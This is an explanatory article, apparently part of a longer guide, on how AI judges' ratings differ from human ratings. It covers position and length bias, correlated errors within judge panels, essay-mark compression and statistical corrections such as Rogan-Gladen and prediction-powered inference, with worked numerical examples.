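| Features, here length | 1 | Essays that differ in length but not in quality |
| Random variation between runs | 2 | Repeated AI marks for the same essay and prompt |

Severity, or how strict or lenient a rater is overall, is the easiest part to measure. It is the difference between the AI's average and the human average, and random human errors mostly cancel out over many essays. Differences between human markers are harder to account for. If the AI averages three marks above the human marker in one module and three below in another, the AI's standard may have changed, or the second marker may be six marks more generous than the first. Only essays marked by both people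 can show which is right.

### Random variation between runs

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times with identical prompts and settings. In one task, SummaC, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its article. In the other, they compared chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The table shows each model's agreement with itself, as Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy on SummaC (averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries):

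| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy for every model. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching off random sampling harms accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses, between 0.2 and 0.7 points, are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs of the same model.

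Newer models can be much steadier. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a Cambridge-led project, three models repeatedly marked the same 100 essays over five days. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Random variation therefore explains very little of the gap between these models and human markers.

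Few studies ask the same person to rate an item twice, so it is harder to tell whether AI judges are noisier than people. On MT-Bench, Qwen3 agreed with itself (0.56) more than two people agreed with each other (0.48). But two people can disagree because their tastes differ as well as because of random error, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen3 is more consistent than a single person.

### Position, length and authorship

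A judge can repeat itself almost perfectly and still be biased by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how often they chose the answer in a given position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away, although each model's agreement with itself on repeated runs was about 0.99. Researchers who use this measure need to remove ties first. An unbiased judge that calls 20% of comparisons a tie picks the first answer only 40% of the time, which would look like a bias of 10 points.

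Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, show what data can separate a position effect from a real preference. Their model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log-odds of choosing A = score of A − score of B ± position effect

The sign is plus when A comes first and minus when it comes second. Suppose a judge chooses A 80% of the time when A is first and 50% when A is second. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 and 0. Half their difference, 0.69, is the position effect. Their average, also 0.69, is the preference with that effect removed, which corresponds to choosing A 67% of the time. Averaging the two percentages instead would give 65%.

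If answer A always comes first, no amount of data can separate the position effect from the difference between the answers' scores. Showing every pair in both orders is the simplest solution, but a circle of comparisons also works. If a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, each time with the first-named answer in first position, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves three times the position effect. This assumes the effect is the same for every pair.

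In tests on three benchmarks, Cai and colleagues showed judges nearly all pairs in only one order. A method that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human votes, while methods that estimated each judge's position effect stayed stable. Removing the position effect doesn't make a judge agree with people, who may value other features differently.

Researchers can test whether an AI judge responds to a particular feature of an answer by editing the text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, start with pairs of answers that people have compared, then add one irrelevant feature, such as a citation or a confident tone. In one of their examples, the wrong answer cites an authoritative-sounding book for the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. A second model removes pairs in which the edit has changed which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues then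 count only pairs that the judge got right before the edit, so that errors it was already making don't count as bias.

This design separates bias from ignorance, but random variation can still look like bias. A judge that gives different verdicts on identical runs will also reverse some verdicts after a harmless edit. Researchers should therefore compare how often verdicts reverse after an edit with how often they reverse when the unedited pairs are judged again. The second model may also miss the same things the judge misses.

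Researchers have most often suspected length as the feature. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between their 21 judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers (below 0.011 for every judge). They used only one prompt template for these comparisons, so other rubrics might give a different result. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that a judge treats length as people do, because if people prefer longer answers, a judge that ignores length will disagree with them.

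A judge may also show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own answers more than they deserve. If a model chooses its own answers 60% of the time, they may be better, so researchers need human votes on the same pairs. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to establish self-preference. These models date from 2023, and the 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues test in 2026 don't include self-preference, so their benchmark can't show whether newer judges have it.

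### A model of the whole gap

Instead of editing answers, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* estimates the effects of many features at once from ordinary ratings. Its statistical model, Bridge, assumes that each answer has a hidden human score, which represents how much people value it. The AI's hidden score depends on the human score and on measured features of the answer:

AI score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature 1 + γ₂ × feature 2 + …

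β shows how strongly the AI's score follows the human score. Each γ shows how far a feature shifts the AI's score relative to people's. To turn a hidden score into a rating, the model uses cut-offs, such as the boundary between a 3 and a 4:

chance of a rating above a cut-off = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cut-off − score))

Bridge gives people and the AI separate cut-offs between scores. A strict judge has higher cut-offs, and a judge that rarely gives a 1 or a 5 has a very low first cut-off and a very high last one. Bridge can therefore separate these two tendencies from the effects of features.

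Suppose an answer is one standard deviation longer than average and has a human score of 1. If the human cut-off for a pass is 0, people pass it 73% of the time. For the AI, β is 1 and γ for length is −0.4, so the AI's score is 0.6. With the same cut-off, it passes the answer 65% of the time. If the AI is also stricter, with a cut-off of 0.5, its pass rate falls to 52%.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so Bridge estimates them in steps:

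1. Find the probability that the AI gives each rating, either from the model's own word probabilities or by running it many times (50 in this study).
2. Find the AI scores and cut-offs that best reproduce those probabilities. For a simple pass or fail, the score is the log-odds of a pass, so an 80% chance gives a score of 1.39.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human ratings from the AI scores and the features. This gives β, every γ and the human cut-offs.
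4. Divide each γ by its standard error to test whether it differs from zero, with a correction for testing many features.

The study applied Bridge to six AI judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. BigGen Bench supplied about 2,780 answers that people had rated from 1 to 5 with detailed rubrics, and Chatbot Arena supplied 5,000 comparisons. The researchers measured 47 features and combined those that were closely related. A negative γ means that people value the feature more than the AI does:

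| Feature | Benchmark | γ across the six judges | Judges with a significant effect (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | BigGen Bench | −0.83 to −0.39 | 6 |
| Positive sentiment | BigGen Bench | −0.31 to −0.12 | 5 |
| Blocks of code | BigGen Bench | 0.07 to 0.22 | 4 |
| Length | Chatbot Arena | −2.05 to −0.54 | 6 |
| Creativity and engagement | Chatbot Arena | −1.27 to −0.32 | 6 |
| Bold text | Chatbot Arena | 0.25 to 0.77 | 6 |

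The length result contradicts the common view that AI judges favour long answers more than people do. Earlier work supported that view by comparing systems' average results, whereas Bridge compares individual answers. The γ values show the direction of each effect more reliably than its size, because each judge has its own score scale.

The effects also seem to depend on the subject. When the researchers looked only at technical questions from Chatbot Arena, they found no significant differences between people and the AI judges. That sample was smaller, so the test may have missed real differences.

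Features may also account for only a modest part of the gap. With only 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge made the AI's predictions of human ratings more accurate even when it used no features and adjusted only β and the cut-offs. Adding features sometimes improved predictions further, but by less. This suggests that much of the mismatch came from how the AI judges used the scale.

Bridge's main assumption is that people and the AI respond to the same underlying quality, and that measured features explain every other systematic difference between their scores. The model does not account for an AI that simply misjudges some answers. Such errors can create a false effect for any feature correlated with quality.

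Suppose longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality. Suppose also that an AI judge ignores length but makes random errors as large as the differences in quality, and repeats the same errors on every run. Knowing an answer's length then helps to predict its human rating, because the AI's score measures quality imperfectly. A simple linear version of the Bridge regression would give a γ of −0.67 for length, as if the AI penalised long answers. Some of the negative values in the table could arise this way. An experiment that changes length without changing quality would test this, but the Bridge study used only existing answers and describes its results as associations rather than causes.

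The sign of γ also matters for any correction. Suppose people add 0.5 points to an answer that is one standard deviation longer than average, while the AI adds 0.2. Removing the AI's preference for length would widen the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.5, so a researcher who wants to predict human ratings should correct only the 0.3-point difference.

### Consistency without a match

Bridge needs human ratings from the start, but researchers can test an AI judge's consistency without any. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* does this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory normally estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of each exam question from the same set of answers. Here, the answer or summary that the AI rates takes the student's place, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question:

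chance of a score of at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (quality − threshold for k)))

An item's quality is the same under every version of the prompt, but each version has its own thresholds and its own value of a, which measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. If the thresholds or a differ between versions, the wording of the prompt is affecting the scores.

The researchers made small changes to each prompt, introducing spelling mistakes, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. They then checked whether the spread of quality among items with the same score varied by no more than 10% between prompt versions, and whether at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflected real differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. They set the models to give the same output every time, so this tests sensitivity to wording rather than random variation.

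None of the seven judges passed both checks on every criterion. On SummEval's news summaries, GPT-4o passed for relevance, fluency and factual consistency, but not for coherence. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning often helped. When GPT-4o judged the naturalness of chatbot dialogue, they reduced its variation between prompts from 28% to 1%.

The second stage compares the AI with people using two measures. The first is the difference in estimated quality between the items the AI scored highest and lowest, divided by the same difference for human scores. A ratio of 1 means moving from the bottom score to the top takes the same difference in quality for the AI as for people. The second measure is the Wasserstein distance between the AI's and people's distributions of estimated quality.

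| Judge and criterion | Variation between prompts | Range compared with people | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual consistency | 5% | 1.89 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, coherence | 18% | 0.98 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o was consistent but matched people poorly, while Llama 4 Maverick was closer to people but too sensitive to wording. The Wasserstein distance compares two sets of scores regardless of which item received which score, so a judge that swapped the best and worst summaries could still have a distance of zero. The researchers therefore also calculated item-level correlations, which were about 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images, so the image judges may have been measuring something different from what people did.

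### Essay marks pulled to the middle

OpRaise looked for these differences in real university marks. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays from three universities. The researchers tried prompts that ranged from a single sentence to a full rubric with the expected distribution of marks. They chose the best prompt for each model on 153 essays, then used it on all 761. The table compares the three models' combined marks with the official ones:

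| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

The researchers suspect that the AI did better at Cambridge because the marks there covered the narrowest range. This could explain why it gave the right degree class more often there, since a judge that gives middling marks will often be right when most essays are middling. But a narrow range normally lowers a correlation, and Cambridge had the highest. Other differences probably matter too. For example, all the Cambridge essays came from supervised exams, while those from Manchester Metropolitan were coursework.

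Every model marked the best essays lower than people did and the worst essays higher. On average, the AI gave several points less to an essay that people marked at 75 and several points more to one they marked at 50. The AI and human averages were equal somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s, near the middle of each university's marks. OpRaise calls this a central tendency bias and reports that none of its prompts removed it.

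Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a smaller study that found a similar pattern. Two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays with four different prompts. They gave weak essays higher marks than humans did and strong essays lower marks, but their average marks were also higher than the human average in all but one case. The higher averages are evidence of leniency, separate from any pull towards the middle.

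### Compression or regression to the mean?

The pull towards the middle could also come from random errors in the *human* marks. An essay with a human mark of 75 may deserve 75, but it may also be a slightly weaker essay that the marker overrated. Because there are more essays near the average than at the extremes, very high marks tend to include some good luck and very low marks some bad luck. A second measurement will therefore usually be closer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The expected true mark is:

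expected true mark = average mark + reliability × (human mark − average mark)

Suppose the average mark is 62 and the reliability of human marks is 0.6. An essay with a human mark of 75 then has an expected true mark of 62 + 0.6 × 13 = 69.8. A judge that always gave the true mark would appear to undermark such essays by 5.2 points on average, overmark those with a human mark of 50 by 4.8, and match the human marks at the average. OpRaise found a very similar pattern, so its comparison of average marks can't show that the AI compresses the scale.

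If human errors caused the pattern, they would also explain why the prompts failed to remove it. An AI could then match the human average at 75 only by overrating good essays or by predicting the marker's mistakes.

OpRaise also reports compression scores, on which 1 means the AI's marks are as spread out as the human marks. The scores range from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. But random errors make human marks more spread out than the true marks. If the score is a ratio of standard deviations, a perfect judge would score 0.77 in the example, which is the square root of the human reliability, so Claude's 0.82 is not evidence of compression.

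Gemini's compression score of 0.47 is harder to explain by human error alone. A judge's correlation with human marks can't exceed the square root of those marks' reliability. The combined AI marks at Cambridge reached a rank correlation of 0.65 with the human marks, so that square root is probably at least about 0.65. A perfect judge would then have a compression score of at least 0.65, well above Gemini's. This is a rough calculation from 133 essays, but it suggests that Gemini compressed the scale there.

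A second human marker can separate the two explanations much more directly. The second person marks the same essays without seeing the first mark, and the researcher groups the essays by the *first* person's marks. Regression to the mean affects the second marker and the AI equally, because neither shares the first marker's random errors. Here are three possible results for essays that the first marker gave 75, with an overall average of 62 for all the markers:

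| Second marker's average | AI's average | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 69.8 | 69.8 | Regression to the mean only |
| 69.8 | 65.9 | 5.2 points of regression and 3.9 of compression |
| 75 | 65.9 | Compression only |

Researchers can use all the essays by fitting two lines, one that predicts the AI's marks from the first marker's and one that predicts the second marker's marks from the first marker's:

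true slope = slope of the AI's line ÷ slope of the second marker's line

In the middle row, the slope is 3.9 ÷ 13 = 0.3 for the AI's line and 7.8 ÷ 13 = 0.6 for the second marker's. Dividing the first by the second gives a true slope of 0.5, so the AI responds to only half of any real difference in quality. A difference in severity doesn't affect this result, because it moves a line up or down without changing its slope.

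The second mark has to be independent of the first. OpRaise used official marks that had gone through the universities' normal moderation. Moderation may make marks more reliable, but a moderator who has seen the first mark can't give an independent second one. Two independent markers may still share a bias, for example towards a fashionable argument. The method would treat that bias as part of the true mark, so it measures compression relative to what human markers have in common.

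Without a second marker, a researcher can group the essays by the AI's marks. If the human marks average 74 for essays the AI gave 70, and 51 for essays it gave 55, the AI is compressing the scale. Random human errors can't produce this pattern, because they cancel out within each group. But the AI's errors can hide it, so the absence of this pattern doesn't rule out compression.

Noise in the human marks is a less convincing explanation for OpRaise's findings about language. The AI models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. These effects were mostly small, but the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. If a feature had a correlation of 0.20 with true quality, it would still have a correlation of about 0.15 with human marks whose reliability was 0.6. The AI models therefore probably give these features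 more weight than human markers do.

Bridge found the opposite pattern for length in chatbot answers, where people valued it more than the AI did. A length correction that works for chatbot answers could therefore make essay marks worse.

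## Does agreement among AI judges show agreement with people?

Researchers often check an AI judge against other AI judges instead of collecting human ratings. In *Magis-Bench*, Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models answer the written exams used to select judges in Brazil, and four AI judges marked the answers. The four ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984 (a measure of agreement between several rankings, where 1 means they are all the same). Pires and colleagues write that this agreement "validates" the use of AI judges, but they had no human marks to compare with the AI marks, and they concede that agreement is not the same as correctness.

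Judges can easily agree on a ranking of whole models when the models' average marks range from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10. The AI judges also had the official marking rubrics, and they gave near-perfect marks to answers that another model had written with access to the rubric. This shows that they can recognise an answer that follows the rubric closely, but not that they would mark an ordinary answer as an examiner would.

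### Why the errors must be independent

Suppose three AI judges are each right on 80% of pass-or-fail items, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three AI judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 98% of the time. But if the three judges share every error, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't improve its accuracy.

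Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. The three independent judges all agree on 52% of items, and they are right on 98.5% of those. The judges that share every error agree on every item and are right on 80%. Someone who sees only the verdicts might prefer the panel with shared errors because its members never disagree.

If the aim is to predict people's judgments, a preference that the AI judges share but people lack also counts as a shared error, even if the preference is reasonable.

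### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, a measure of whether two judges err on the same items more often than their accuracies imply. It is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each judge was right or wrong on each item, instead of on the verdicts themselves.

The overlap is the share of items on which both judges are right or both are wrong. If each judge is right on 80 of 100 items and their errors are independent, we expect both to be right on 64 and both to be wrong on 4, an overlap of 0.68. If they are actually both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, the observed overlap is 0.84, and error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

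Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks. In one test, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between pairs of people. It was 0.71 between two networks with quite different designs, but only about 0.07 between either network and a person. These networks are much older than today's AI judges and did a different task, but the results show that AI systems can make errors that are very similar to one another's and almost unrelated to people's.

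Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, even if they differ, which is a drawback when items have more than two possible answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that counts different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that a model gives each answer, when available. Suppose the 100 items above have four options each. Error consistency is 0.50 whether or not the two judges choose the same wrong answers, but CAPA is 0.54 if they choose the same wrong answer on all 12 shared errors and 0.19 if they choose different ones on all 12.

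### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also agree on those. But random choice doesn't explain why more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

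An AI judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges decide whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). The relationship held after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral verdict.

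Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. When a small model labelled the training data for a larger one, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. All these results are correlations, and the researchers note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

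### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a panel. The nine judges came from seven companies and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset that Elangovan and colleagues also used. The majority label of 100 people served as the right answer. A formula from survey statistics converts the judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

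effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation between errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

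Items that are hard for people too explain only some of the overlap in the AI judges' errors. Kohli calculated that ten human labels per item were worth 5.8 independent votes on the same data, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 between two people's errors. The AI judges' errors were nearly five times as strongly correlated. Some of the remaining overlap may arise because the AI judges apply a different standard than people do. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of their labels were "contradiction", although people gave that label to only a sixth of all items.

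The formula requires the correlation between errors, but *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) uses the correlation between verdicts. It finds that 16 votes from one AI judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Calculated this way, nine perfect judges would count as a single vote because their verdicts would always be identical.

### Three correlations

Many criteria have no right answer to count errors against. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* instead compares how closely AI judges agree with each other, how closely they agree with people, and how closely people agree with each other. The study covers 42 AI judges and two collections of questions and answers in Indian languages. Its main results come from the collection about health, finance and everyday life, where three people and five AI judges rated 1,182 answers in eight languages. Each figure is the average correlation between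 two individual raters:

| Criterion | AI–AI | AI–human | Human–human | AI–human as a share of human–human | AI–human, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% | 0.67 |

Task quality is the easiest criterion to check because it measures whether the answer meets the stated requirements. The study treats the other two criteria as subjective. On those two, the AI judges agreed with each other about as closely as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. A researcher who looked only at agreement among the AI judges would miss this gap.

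The last column gives the AI–human correlation after Spearman's correction, with the AI–AI and human–human correlations as the two reliabilities. The corrected correlation would be 1 if AI judges and people valued the same things and differed only through unrelated random errors. It is also roughly the correlation that would be found between the average ratings of a very large AI panel and a very large human panel. For linguistic acceptability, it is 0.207 ÷ √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58.

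The AI judges agreed with each other more than with people in all eight languages, by margins ranging from 0.005 in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali. The study used only three human raters per answer and five AI judges, one of them GPT-4, so the figures may not hold for other people or newer models. The contrast between checkable and subjective criteria also depends on only one checkable criterion.

### Why more judges and more training didn't close the gap

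The study expresses each correlation as an angle. Subtracting a judge's average score from each of that judge's scores for the 1,182 answers gives a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two judges' arrows equals the correlation between their scores. Arrows that point the same way have an angle of 0° and a correlation of 1, and unrelated scores are at about 90°. The angle adds no information, but it makes the effect of averaging easier to see. Averaging several judges cancels the parts of their arrows that point in different directions and keeps the direction they share, so it can't correct a shared direction that differs from the human one.

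The table shows angles to the average of two human raters. The person is the third rater, so people and AI judges face the same target, as in a matched human baseline. The last two columns are estimates from the averaging formula given earlier:

| Criterion | One AI judge | Five AI judges | One person | Very many AI judges | Very many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° | about 48° | about 37° |
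| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° | about 65° | about 44° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° | about 61° | about 43° |

Five AI judges together did better than one person on task quality, but slightly worse on the other two criteria. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* estimates that no panel of these judges, however large, would match one person on the subjective criteria. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the gain from each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, whereas gains from averaging shrink more slowly. By the averaging formula, eight to ten similar judges could match one person on hallucinations, and a very large panel would come close on linguistic acceptability. But one person is a low standard for a large panel, and the AI judges would still be far behind a large panel of people.

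The researchers trained three open models on human ratings and preferences for the second collection, which contains health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Before training, the models' scores had about a third of the spread of the human scores. Afterwards the spread matched, but the angle between the models' scores and the human scores stayed at 87° to 88°. At most 3.5% of the change in the models' scores, measured by squared size, was towards the human ratings. Training mainly exaggerated existing differences between answers or changed scores in ways unrelated to the human ratings. Putting a few human-rated examples in the prompt worked about as well as any method, and raised one model's correlation with human ratings from 0.11 to 0.18.

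The health collection combines ratings from 15 people into one set of scores, so we can't tell how much the low correlations are due to noise in those ratings.

### Agreement from a shared rubric

AI judges may also agree because they all received the same incomplete instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They expected Jev's different design to produce different errors. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded items and checked the language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

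On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower average scores than people did. The difference was largest for essays by learners of English, where people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels and none of these judges put more than about 4% there. The human raters may have followed marking conventions that the AI judges' instructions left out. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't tell whether the cause was this, similar training data, or a general tendency to avoid top marks. They suggest testing the marking-conventions explanation by giving the AI judges sample essays for each level, or by giving untrained people the AI judges' instructions.

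AI judges may agree strongly with each other because their ratings are less noisy than people's. On one of the seven sets, the judges had a weighted kappa of 0.70 with each other and 0.46 with the human label. A human rater compared with the other raters reached only 0.39, so the judges' lower agreement with the human label may reflect noise in the human ratings rather than errors the judges share.

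### What a panel is good for

A panel can still cancel biases that its members don't share. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models had 37% less bias than the average single judge when rating sentiment, and 35% less when rating toxicity.

In Kohli's MNLI test, the panel was right on 72.0% of items, clearly better than the average judge's 67.5%. But it barely beat its best member, and on three other datasets the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. A researcher without human labels can't tell which judge is best, so a panel is safer than picking one at random. If the researcher has enough labels to identify the best judge, a panel may cost more without being more accurate.

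Choosing judges from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A better approach is to measure how much the judges' errors overlap on labelled items and choose accurate judges that make different mistakes.

Disagreement within a panel can also show which items need a person's attention. Kohli's judges tended to disagree more on items that divided people, although the correlation was only 0.30. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those (9%). On the other 681, the majority was wrong on 251 (37%). Sending every disputed item to a person would have exposed all but the 29 unanimous errors, or 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have required a person to review 68% of the items.

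## How can a small set of human ratings correct a large set of AI ratings?

Estimating the average human verdict takes far fewer human ratings than finding the right verdict on each item. Suppose a chatbot has given 10,000 answers, and a researcher wants to know what share of them people would pass. An AI judge rates all 10,000, and people rate a random 200. People pass 160 of the 200. The AI passes 95% of those 160 and fails 30% of the other 40, the same proportions as in the earlier 100-answer table.

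The AI passes 90% of the 10,000 answers. With so many ratings, random error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, but the figure is about 10 points too high, and more AI ratings won't change that. The 200 human ratings don't have this bias. On their own, they give a pass rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. Researchers combine the two sets to try to remove the AI's bias and narrow this interval.

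Estimates from uncorrected AI ratings can consistently miss the true value. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used two AI judges to estimate how often Chatbot Arena users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the 90% intervals from raw AI verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

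### Two ways to remove the bias

The error-rate correction starts from how the AI treats good and bad answers. It passes 95% of the answers that people pass and 70% of those that people fail. If people would pass a share h of all answers, then:

AI pass rate = 0.95 × h + 0.70 × (1 − h) = 0.70 + 0.25 × h

The AI's pass rate is 0.90, so h = 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

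The additive correction uses only the average difference between AI and human ratings. On the 200 answers that both rated, the AI passes 90% and people pass 80%. Subtracting this 10-point difference from the AI's 90% on the full set also gives 80%. Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this idea and also works for scores on a scale. Both methods adjust only the average, whereas Bridge's feature-level correction adjusts the prediction for each answer.

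### Why they disagree about a new system

Now the developer releases a new version of the chatbot, and the AI passes 93% of its answers. If the researcher reuses the old human ratings, the two corrections give very different results:

- Error-rate correction: (0.93 − 0.70) ÷ 0.25 = 92%
- Additive correction: 93% − 10 points = 83%

The error-rate correction assumes the AI still passes 95% of good answers and 70% of bad ones. Its pass rate can then range from 70%, if every answer is bad, to 95%, if every answer is good, so a small rise implies a large improvement in the answers. The additive correction assumes the AI's pass rate is still 10 percentage points higher than people's would be.

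These assumptions conflict whenever the quality of the answers changes. If people would pass 92% of the new answers and the AI's error rates are the same, the AI's excess shrinks from 10 points to 1. If people would pass only 83%, and the AI still passes 95% of those good answers, it must pass 83% of the bad ones instead of 70%. That could happen if the new answers contain subtler mistakes.

Lee and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume stable error rates when the judge and prompt stay the same and only the share of good answers changes. In their simulation, the error-rate correction stayed accurate when the human-rated set had a different share of good answers from the full set, but the additive correction did not. The simulation was built with stable error rates, so it did not test that assumption.

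Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose answer key took the place of human ratings. In one comparison, Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. It separated right from wrong answers much better for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B. The share of right answers it passed exceeded the share of wrong answers it passed by 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.25 in the chatbot example.

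| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key (true lead) | +4.8 | |
| Raw AI verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted additive correction, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the result much worse than no correction at all, and the problem was not apparent from the interval. Only the weighted additive correction put the right model ahead, and it made the lead three times too large. Checking first whether the judge is equally accurate on both models helps, but it isn't enough. On mathematics questions, this check showed no clear difference in the judge's accuracy, and the models themselves were almost equally accurate. The shared error rates still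 put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The researcher with the new chatbot therefore needs fresh human ratings. If people would pass 83% of its answers, 100 ratings would give an interval of about 76% to 90%. If they would pass 92%, the interval would be about 87% to 97%. With 100 ratings, the researcher could usually tell which correction was closer, or that neither was close. The researcher can also use the new ratings in place of the old ones in both corrections, which should then agree apart from random error.

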